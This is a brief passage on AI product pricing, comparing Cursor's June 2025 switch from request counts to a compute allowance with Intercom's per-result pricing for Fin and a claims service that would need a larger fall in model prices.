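Cursor had to change its $20 plan in June 2025, replacing a set number of requests with a fixed amount of computing. Falling token prices had not made the old plan sustainable, because heavy users used more than they paid for and coders kept wanting the newest models. Fin charged for each result, and Reid says GPT-4 was already intelligent enough for most of its work, so Intercom could keep the savings as models got cheaper. The claims service resembles Fin in both respects, but it needs a price fall more than three times as large.
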